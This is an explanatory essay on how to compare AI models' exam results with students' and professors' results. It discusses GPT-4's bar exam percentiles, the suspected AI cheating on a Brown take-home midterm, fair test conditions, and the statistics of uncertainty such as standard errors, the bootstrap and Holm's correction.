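The percentiles for the Illinois groups come from published charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and estimated their spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4's 298, including 31% who fail. The other 31% pass with a lower score than GPT-4. Since 69% pass in total, GPT-4 scores higher than 45% of those who pass (31/69). The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but its table and method both support the 45th.

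The 15th percentile for the written half is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by leaving out everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed. Some of them would have made up the difference on the multiple-choice questions and passed, so GPT-4's true percentile among successful candidates was probably somewhat higher.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 passed needs no percentile, since its score of 298 is well above 270. For a comparison with law graduates, first-time candidates are the natural group. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argued that a comparison with lawyers should use only those who passed. This is reasonable, but ranking at the 45th percentile in that group does not mean that GPT-4 was slightly worse at law than the typical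 lawyer. Candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, and the exam doesn't test what lawyers learn in practice.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected the conclusion of an earlier draft by Martínez. Their finding that GPT-4 passed is not in doubt, but the February chart is a poor basis for a claim about "test takers" in general, because it covers an unusually weak group.

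Martínez also questions the 140 points for the written half. The researchers marked GPT-4's essays against published examples of good answers, without a formal rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. They did give blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were at least as high. If the true score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would still have passed, but would have fallen from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half.

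### Did the students do the work themselves?

A student baseline should measure what people can do without a chatbot. Marks for unsupervised work are now weak evidence of that, and the Brown University economics course mentioned earlier shows how misleading they can be.

Roberto Serrano normally held his exams in the classroom, but after a gunman killed two Brown students in December 2025, he gave his class a take-home midterm to spare them the stress. The exam was closed-book with no time limit, and he made it harder than usual. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that the 86 students averaged 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, and that 40 of them scored 100. One question had a short, direct proof, but many students gave the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced when the graders gave it the question.

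Serrano then moved the final exam to the classroom. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that 18 students dropped the course and nine did not turn up for the exam. The other 59 averaged about 48 percent, and 19 of them failed. Only two came within 10% of their midterm mark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*.

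The departures cannot explain the fall in the average. Even if all 27 students who left had scored 100 on the midterm, the other 59 would still have averaged at least 93, so their average fell by about 45 points. The departures may have made the fall look smaller. Of the 40 students with full marks on the midterm, 22 left, compared with five of the other 46. If they left because they could not do the work unaided, the final average would have been lower had they taken the exam. Counting the nine absentees as zeros lowers it to about 42, and counting all 27 who left as zeros lowers it to about 33.

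Several things besides AI could have contributed. Students had three hours for the final, and some may have found it hard to sit in a classroom so soon after the shooting. Some had also worked together on the midterm. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports that students who often studied together had lost points on the same questions. Svrluga's *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* (2026) reports that enrolment was about triple the normal number and that Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams had attracted students. Students who expected to take the final at home may have studied less for it.

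Widespread use of AI is still the most plausible main explanation, because the midterm average was exceptionally high even though the exam was harder than usual. The averages do not show how many students used AI, or which ones. Brown said Serrano had not given it the details it needed for a formal ruling, according to Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026).

If a model had taken the midterm and scored 90, it would have lost to this class by 6 points but beaten the average of earlier classes, which took easier exams, by at least 10. If many of the 86 students handed in ChatGPT's answers, comparing the model with this class largely means comparing it with ChatGPT.

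Brown is a single course, but *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one without any. These tasks made up 24% of the average course, so the expected effect there is about 3 points. The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for a large part of the grade. In the other courses, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

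Supervised exams are the best source of student marks because supervision makes it hard for students to use ChatGPT. A researcher who has only take-home exams could use marks from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but an old exam is more likely to be in the model's training data. A supervised exam first held after the model's release avoids both problems.

Even marks from supervised exams may not show what students could do before chatbots existed. The Decoder describes a study of more than 26,000 Chinese school pupils whose homework marks rose by 18% and exam marks fell by 20% within six months after they started using AI. Sylvia Kuo, an economist at Brown, told the student newspaper that scores on her exams had fallen in the past year, although the content was roughly the same. If university students are learning less because they rely on AI, a model's lead over them could grow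 even if the model does not improve.

### Which conditions need to be equal?

The model and the students don't need equal conditions to support the claim that the model can answer the material. The table covers the other two claims people base on these studies.

| Condition | "A student would pass with its answers" | "The model does better than the students" |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Allow for copying out the answers | Report the difference |
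| Notes | Allow whatever the student could paste in | Equalise |
| Teaching | Leave unequal | Report results with and without course notes |
| Stakes | Not relevant | Use student marks from an exam that counted |
| Choice of questions | Follow the exam's rules | Equalise |
| Handwriting | Equalise | Equalise |

A time limit affects students and models too differently to equalise, but a researcher can estimate how many marks students lost because of it. Suppose a quarter of the students never reached the last question, which was worth 20 marks, and those who reached it averaged 12. The whole class then averaged 9 on that question, so the time limit may have lowered the class average by up to 3 marks. The effect was probably smaller, because slow students tend to be weaker. If the model beat the class average by only 2 marks, the time limit could explain the whole lead.

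It is fair to give the model and the students the same access to materials during the exam, and to report that the model's preparation was different. Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had learned from so much text. But students also learn from books before a closed-book exam, and a model without search or files can't look anything up during it either. The model and the students differ in how much text they have learned from and retained.

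**Teaching.** The model did not attend the lectures, which is part of the test if the claim is that a student would pass. Readers need results both with and without course notes if the claim is that the model does better than the students, as explained earlier.

**Stakes.** Students work harder when an exam affects their grade. Volunteers who take one for a researcher may skip the revision or give up on a long question, which makes the model look better. The Thai bar exam described earlier has this weakness because it was a mock exam that didn't count towards anyone's licence. Using student marks from a real exam solves the problem, since the stakes don't affect the model's performance.

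**Choice of questions.** Suppose students must answer three of five questions, each worth 20 marks, and the model would earn 16, 15, 14, 12 and 9 on the five. If the researcher counts the best three of its five answers, the model gets 45 out of 60. If three questions were chosen at random, it would get about 40 on average. Students have to choose before they know their marks, so the model should too. The researcher can include the exam's instruction in the prompt and submit only the answers the model chose to give.

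The model's answers should be in the same format as the students', because a difference can reveal which answers came from the model. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers entered o3 in the exams that American law reviews use to select student editors, transcribing its answers into the same medium and layout as the applicants'. The law reviews marked them blind where possible. But copying a model's answers by hand does not make the conditions fully equal, because students lose time to writing and may lose marks for untidy handwriting that a careful copy would avoid.

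Researchers should report any difference that remains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If the human result is not an average or the same measure as the model's, the researchers should explain why.

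If OpenAI had answered these questions for the bar exam, readers would have known that the "test takers" were February candidates. The list also helps when researchers borrow a baseline from another study. Godoy, for example, compared models with student averages that other researchers had published for Brazil's 2024 national exam, but the models did not receive questions that required figures. The comparison is unequal unless the student averages leave out the same questions.

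### Professors as the baseline

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led tutoring study mentioned earlier, used professors rather than students as the baseline. It compared AI answers with those of sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools. The professors contributed questions of the kind that first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor wrote short answers to some of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM also answered the questions, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook that all the professors used.

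The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one in each pair they would rather give to a student. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All sixteen professors chose the AI answers more often than their colleagues'. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

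Individual professors varied widely around the average, winning between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI systems. The best professor did about as well as the systems, so the result supports the claim "better than most of these professors" more firmly than "better than law professors".

Style may explain some of the AI's lead. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, but longer answers still won more often. Salinas and colleagues found that length, readability and similar features could account for only part of the lead.

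The professors had to pick one answer from each pair, even if both were poor or nearly equal. Their choices show which answer they preferred, but not how good it was or how much better than the other. An invented example with marks out of 20 shows how a model can win most comparisons but have a lower average mark than the students.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
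|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Professor | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The model wins three of the four comparisons, or 75%, but loses the lead because of its one bad answer. The low rate of harmful answers in the Stanford-led study suggests that this did not happen often there, but win rates alone cannot rule it out.

The judges' instructions also differ from an examiner's. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, a grade under examination law applies a stated standard to an answer, and the examiner has to justify the grade. A professor who prefers an answer because a first-year student would find it more helpful is not applying that standard. In an exam, the less helpful answer might earn more marks because it cites an extra case.

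Preferences have an advantage over marks, because a strict professor and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. *SoK* cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide and agreed only moderately. But judges can also disagree about which answer is better. When two judges in the Stanford-led study compared the same answers from Gemini and a professor, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases.

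Part of this agreement comes from the general preference for the AI's answers. Two judges who each picked at random, choosing Gemini's answer 76% of the time, would agree 64% of the time. Salinas and colleagues conclude from a more detailed analysis that the professors shared a professional standard. The figures for policy questions support this conclusion much better than those for hypothetical cases.

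To combine results from many pairs, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every examinee a strength, s. The probability that A beats B is

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A beats B 75% of the time, A's strength is three times B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's strength is nine times C's, so A should beat C 90% of the time. This method can rank examinees who were never compared directly. It ranked Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

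The study contains no student answers, so it cannot show whether the AI systems beat students. Researchers could add student answers to the same exam questions and ask professors to compare them with a model's in the same way, without knowing who wrote which. The professors would still need to mark the answers to establish whether any deserved to pass.

### Does an equal mark mean equal knowledge?

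A model and a student who each earn 60 out of 100 under equal conditions may not know the subject equally well, because an exam tests only a sample of what a course covers. Examiners rely on certain skills usually going together in students. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost always state the definitions in it, so the examiner doesn't need to test every definition. Those skills may not go together in a model. On the Karlsruhe exams, for example, some models could explain deep learning but miscounted the words in a text.

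A mark describes the work, not the examinee, so a fair examiner must give identical scripts the same mark, whoever wrote them. Students also have uneven knowledge, and one who crams the night before may pass without understanding much. Universities still mark that student on the script alone, so it would be unfair to hold a model to a different standard.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the mark. The reply settles whether the model's script earned 60 and whether a student who handed it in would have passed, but not whether the model could do other work that students who score 60 can usually do. People can predict this for students from long experience of how their skills go together, but someone has to test the model on that other work.

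Results by question can show where the prediction is likely to fail. The researcher can compare the model with students who earned about the same total, as in this invented exam.

| | Definitions (20) | Calculations (30) | Proofs (30) | New problems (20) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of students with about 60 marks | 17 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 60 |
| Model | 9 | 28 | 20 | 3 | 60 |

The model's total could lead a lecturer to assume wrongly that it knew the definitions. But the model's results are unusual only if few students have similar ones, so the researcher also needs the spread of the students' marks on each part. If the definitions marks of students with about 60 points have a standard deviation of 2, the model's 9 is far outside the normal range, but if the standard deviation is 6, several students may have done just as badly.

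GPT-4's bar exam result shows why the spread matters. Its multiple-choice score was 18 points higher than its written score, a gap of about one standard deviation on either half. Many people are also better at one half than the other, so this gap is not necessarily strong evidence of an unusual combination of skills. If candidates' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, nearly one in ten candidates would have a gap at least as large in the same direction.

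The models' marks on the Karlsruhe questions correlated moderately with the students' averages. These correlations are hard to interpret because an individual student's marks would not match the class average perfectly either. To learn how unusual the models were, the researchers would have needed to calculate the same correlation for individual students.

Even complete results for each question cover only what the exam tested. To find out whether the model has the skills that examiners usually take for granted, a researcher has to add questions on those skills and also give those questions to some students.

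### When the scores reach the maximum

Equal marks are the weakest evidence of equal knowledge when both are full marks, because of the ceiling effect described earlier. An examinee who only just solved every question gets the same 100% as one who could have solved much harder ones.

A high student average also limits the model's possible lead. On the Brown midterm, even a perfect script would have scored only 4 points above the class average of 96. It would have beaten 46 of the 86 students and tied with the other 40, so its percentile would have depended on how the researcher counted ties. It would have been at the 53rd percentile if ties didn't count, the 77th if each counted as half, and the 100th if each counted in full. A study that reports a percentile near the top of the scale should therefore state the number of ties.

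Statistical correction cannot recover differences that the exam did not measure. Harder questions can reveal them, but students have to answer those questions too before anyone can say that the model beat them. If another exam is impractical, professors can compare the existing answers in anonymous pairs, because one full-mark proof may be clearer or more general than another. This requires the best students' scripts as well as their marks.

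## How certain is a difference between the model and the students?

Suppose a model averages 6 percentage points more than the students on an exam with 40 equally weighted questions. With 40 different questions on the same course, its lead might have been 12 points, or the students might have been ahead. Chance also affects which answers the model produces, who marks them and which students take the exam.

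| Source of chance | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Compare the results across many questions or several exams | More questions |
| Model's answers | Run the model again on the same exam | More samples |
| Markers | Have several people mark the same scripts independently | More markers |
| Students | Look at the spread of marks in the class, or at several classes | More students |

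Whether the choice of questions adds uncertainty depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, separates performance on a test's questions from performance on similar questions in general. A lecturer who asks whether the model beat the class on last June's exam can treat the questions as fixed. A claim that the model is better at the subject needs a wider margin of error, because other questions might have given a different result.

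### Comparing the marks question by question

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that margin by treating the questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. This is an approximation, because examiners don't choose questions at random.

For each question, the researcher subtracts the students' average mark from the model's mark, both in percent. The average of the 40 differences is the model's lead. If s is their standard deviation and n the number of questions, the standard error of the lead is

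s / √n.

The standard error is roughly how far the measured lead would typically be from the lead over the whole pool. If s is 25 points, the standard error is 25/√40, or about 4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured lead, from about −2 to 14, so the model may be far ahead of the students or slightly behind them.

Working with differences makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for everyone lowers both marks. Suppose the model's marks have a standard deviation of 29 points across questions, the students' averages have one of 15, and the two correlate at 0.5, as was typical at Karlsruhe. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of the differences is

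29² + 15² − 2 × 0.5 × 29 × 15 = 631,

which gives a standard deviation of about 25. A researcher who ignored the pairing would leave out the last term and get a standard deviation of 33 and a standard error of 5.2. It would then take about 70% more questions to reach the same precision.

For a margin of 4 points either way, the exam would need (1.96 × 25/4)² questions, or about 150. Even then, the study would miss a true lead of 4 points about half the time, because the interval would include zero whenever the measured lead was less than 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, a researcher using Miller's formula for planning a study replaces 1.96 with 2.80 and needs just over 300 questions.

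Few university exams have that many questions, and unequal weights increase the uncertainty. If one question is worth half the marks and five others are worth a tenth each, the total difference is about as uncertain as on an exam with 3.3 equally weighted questions, assuming the differences vary equally on all six.

The usual formula can also make the interval too narrow when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated exams with right-or-wrong questions. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. Wilson's formula, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend among other alternatives, gives an interval from 84% to 100% for the same result. For questions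 with partial marks, the researcher can replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.02 for 40 questions and 4.30 for three.

### Why 20 samples do not make 20 exams

The variance of 625 (25²) in the example comes partly from the questions and partly from the model's varying answers. Suppose the questions account for 400 and the answers for 225. The table shows what the researcher gains from 20 times as much work.

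| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One script for one exam | √(625/40) | 4.0 |
| 20 scripts for the same exam | √((400 + 225/20)/40) | 3.2 |
| One script for each of 20 exams | √(625/800) | 0.9 |

With unlimited samples on one exam, the standard error would still be 3.2. Treating the 800 answers from that exam as answers to 800 different questions would give 0.9, less than a third of the correct figure.

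How much it helps to sample more answers per question depends on the comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on a large multiple-choice test. With the same total number of answers, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that covered more questions first. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that when two models answer the same questions, the variation between samples is usually larger than the variation between questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. Students' average marks probably follow a model's marks less closely than another model's would, so extra samples are likely to help less in a comparison with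 students.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make up for having too few questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. This removes the variation between samples but triples the variance between questions.

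### Grouping the parts of a question

The formula also assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. This is usually false if the 40 questions are really ten problems with four parts each. For example, a model that analyzes a circuit incorrectly in part (a) will probably lose marks on parts (b), (c) and (d) too.

Suppose the differences on two parts of the same problem correlate at 0.5. The variance of the average is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as it would be if the parts were independent, so the standard error rises from 4.0 to 6.2 and the 95% interval widens to about −6 to 18. If the differences on all four parts of a problem were always equal, the exam would contain only ten independent observations.

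The simplest solution is to combine the parts of each problem into one difference between the model and the students, then calculate the standard error from those ten differences. Miller found that grouping related questions made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and about three times as large on another. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the grouped formula tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow with so few problems.

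### Adding the uncertainty from markers and students

A single marker may consistently favor or penalize the model's style. If this preference typically changes the model's lead by 3 points, the standard error in the original example rises from 4 to √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. Adding questions cannot bring it below 3, because the same person marks them all. Having three independent markers each mark everything would reduce the error due to marker preference from 3 points to about 1.7.

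Anand (2026) measured this limit for language models used as graders in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. On one benchmark, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one with 77. One grader could not have reached a slightly higher reliability target with any number of questions. When the graders chose the better of two answers, their individual biases towards particular models almost disappeared. The same arithmetic applies to professors, though these figures may not.

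If the claim extends beyond this particular class, the students add uncertainty too. With a standard deviation of 15 marks, the average of 100 students has a standard error of 1.5, which raises the standard error of the lead only from 4.0 to about 4.2. With ten students, the standard error of their average is 4.7, which is more than the questions contribute.

### The difference in the Thai bar exam

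In the Thai mock bar exam, the eight models averaged 13.12 marks out of 30 and the 42 people averaged 12.04. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give standard deviations of 5.28 for the models and 4.65 for the people. The standard error of the difference is

√(5.28²/8 + 4.65²/42) = 2.0.

The models' lead of 1.08 marks is about half a standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5 marks, so the result does not show which group was better. The standard deviation of the models' totals in the paper's table is 4.9 rather than 5.28, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 but doesn't change the conclusion.

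The eight models contribute 87% of the variance in this calculation, so testing more people would hardly reduce the uncertainty. The researchers chose the models deliberately, to cover expensive and freely downloadable ones, but the calculation treats them as a random sample from a larger population, such as all the models available in early 2026. Had the researchers left out the three weakest, the average would have been 15.8. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually select them on purpose and don't want to generalise to models at large. The average of a chosen list describes only that list, so comparing each model with the people separately is usually more informative.

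The standard error of 2.0 also treats the three questions as fixed. The models trailed the students by 0.86 marks on the first question and led by 0.80 and 1.14 on the other two. If the three questions are a sample from a larger pool, the margin of error on the total lead of 1.08 marks is about 8 marks either way.

Three questions are too few even to estimate the margin of error reliably. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, about 8 marks more than the average person. Claude's lead was similar on every question, so the formula gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 12 marks. Gemini earned most of its lead on the first question, so its interval runs from −8 to 24. The exam probably didn't measure Claude's lead almost four times as precisely as Gemini's. Claude's leads on the three questions may have been similar by chance.

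### What the Reading resampling measured

GPT-4's 83.4% success rate against random groups of students at the University of Reading comes from repeated draws. For a module with 16 GPT-4 scripts, for example, Scarfe and colleagues drew 16 student scripts at random and checked whether GPT-4's median mark was higher than the students'. They returned the student scripts to the pool and repeated the process for a total of 100,000 draws, using the same GPT-4 scripts each time.

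GPT-4 scored higher than the students in nearly 100% of the draws in four modules and in 19% in the third-year module, where it had only three scripts. The overall figure is consistent with a simple average of the five modules, in which the three third-year scripts count as much as the 16 from a first-year module. Weighting the modules by the number of GPT-4 scripts would give about 96%. Neither figure is the chance that a single GPT-4 script scores higher than a single student's script.

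The method also makes a modest lead look more certain in modules with more student scripts. Suppose student marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and GPT-4's median is 5 points above the students' average. That median would beat a single random student's mark 69% of the time, the median of three students 77%, and the median of 16 about 95%. An easier figure to interpret, from the same study, is that only 16% of student scripts earned more than GPT-4's median mark in their module.

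The 100,000 draws make the calculation precise, but they do not add evidence. They show how the comparison changes with the students drawn, while the questions, the markers and GPT-4's scripts stay fixed. The results are strong evidence that these scripts did well against these students in four modules. They are much weaker evidence about other exams, because there were only five. Even if GPT-4 and the students were equally likely to come out ahead on any exam, one side or the other would lead on at least four out of five more than a third of the time, though this count ignores the size of the leads.

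### Why repeated outputs are not separate examinees

GPT-4 wrote all 16 scripts in a first-year module at Reading with the same prompt, so they were less independent than scripts by 16 students. Each contained answers to four of the six questions, for a total of 64 answers, or about 11 per question. If GPT-4 misunderstood a question, many of the scripts could contain the same mistake, which a different model or prompt might have avoided.

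*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing a study's size on the number of independent units, such as different prompts, rather than the number of outputs. The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about GPT-4's average on one exam with one prompt, each new script is a separate observation. But the 63 scripts at Reading all come from a single model, so they count as only one observation for a claim about language models in general.

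### How the bootstrap works

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the results. For an exam with 40 questions, a computer draws 40 of them at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the model's lead on this new set, then repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the leads form the 95% confidence interval.

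For a simple average, bootstrapping gives nearly the same interval as the standard error, so Miller considers it unnecessary in most cases. It is more useful for a median or a percentile, whose standard errors have no simple formula. But it does not make up for having few questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

The computer has to draw whatever would be new if someone repeated the study. If the questions have several parts, it should draw whole problems, and if the claim covers other students, it should draw whole student scripts. To include the variation between GPT-4's scripts at Reading, it would have to draw from those too. The three third-year scripts can be drawn in only ten combinations, so the bootstrap could provide very little information about what a fourth might have scored.

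### Testing many models and reporting the best

If ten models are all exactly as good as the students, and their measured leads have independent errors with a standard error of 4 points, the top-scoring model will lead by about 6 points on average. The effect is somewhat smaller when all the models take the same exam, because an easy set of questions helps them all. Claude's and Gemini's leads in the Thai exam may be inflated in this way, since they were the top two of eight models.

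The safest approach is to name one model as the main comparison before the test. Another option is to test the highest-scoring model again on a new exam and report only the second result. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about several models can use Holm's correction. It starts from each model's p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference.

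Suppose the differences between three models and the students have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, all below the usual limit of 0.05. Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and 0.01 is below that limit. The next limit is 0.05/2, or 0.025, and 0.03 is above it, so the procedure stops without testing the third. Only the first model's difference from the students counts as established.

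### Testing for equality or a pass

An interval that includes zero does not show that the model and the students are equally good. In the example with 40 questions, the model could still be 14 points better. To show that they are about equal, the researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 points. The usual test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and 5. A lead of 1 point on 150 questions, with a standard deviation of 25, gives an interval from about −2.4 to 4.4 and passes. The same lead on 40 questions gives an interval from about −5.5 to 7.5 and fails, because 40 questions are too few to rule out a difference of 5 points.

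Testing whether the model passes is easier than testing whether it differs from the students, because the pass mark is fixed and no student data are needed. The total mark shows whether one script passed one exam, apart from any doubt about the marking. Estimating how often the model would pass the same exam requires repeated attempts. If it passes nine times out of ten, the 95% interval for its pass rate is about 60% to 98% by Wilson's formula.

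A claim about similar exams has to allow for the questions being different. Suppose the model averages 60% on 40 questions, the pass mark is 50%, and its marks have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the model's average is 2.1 standard errors above the pass mark. This is good evidence that it would average more than 50% over many such exams. It could still fail the next one, because those questions may happen to be harder for it. Allowing for the uncertainty in both exams, the chance that it passes is about 93%.
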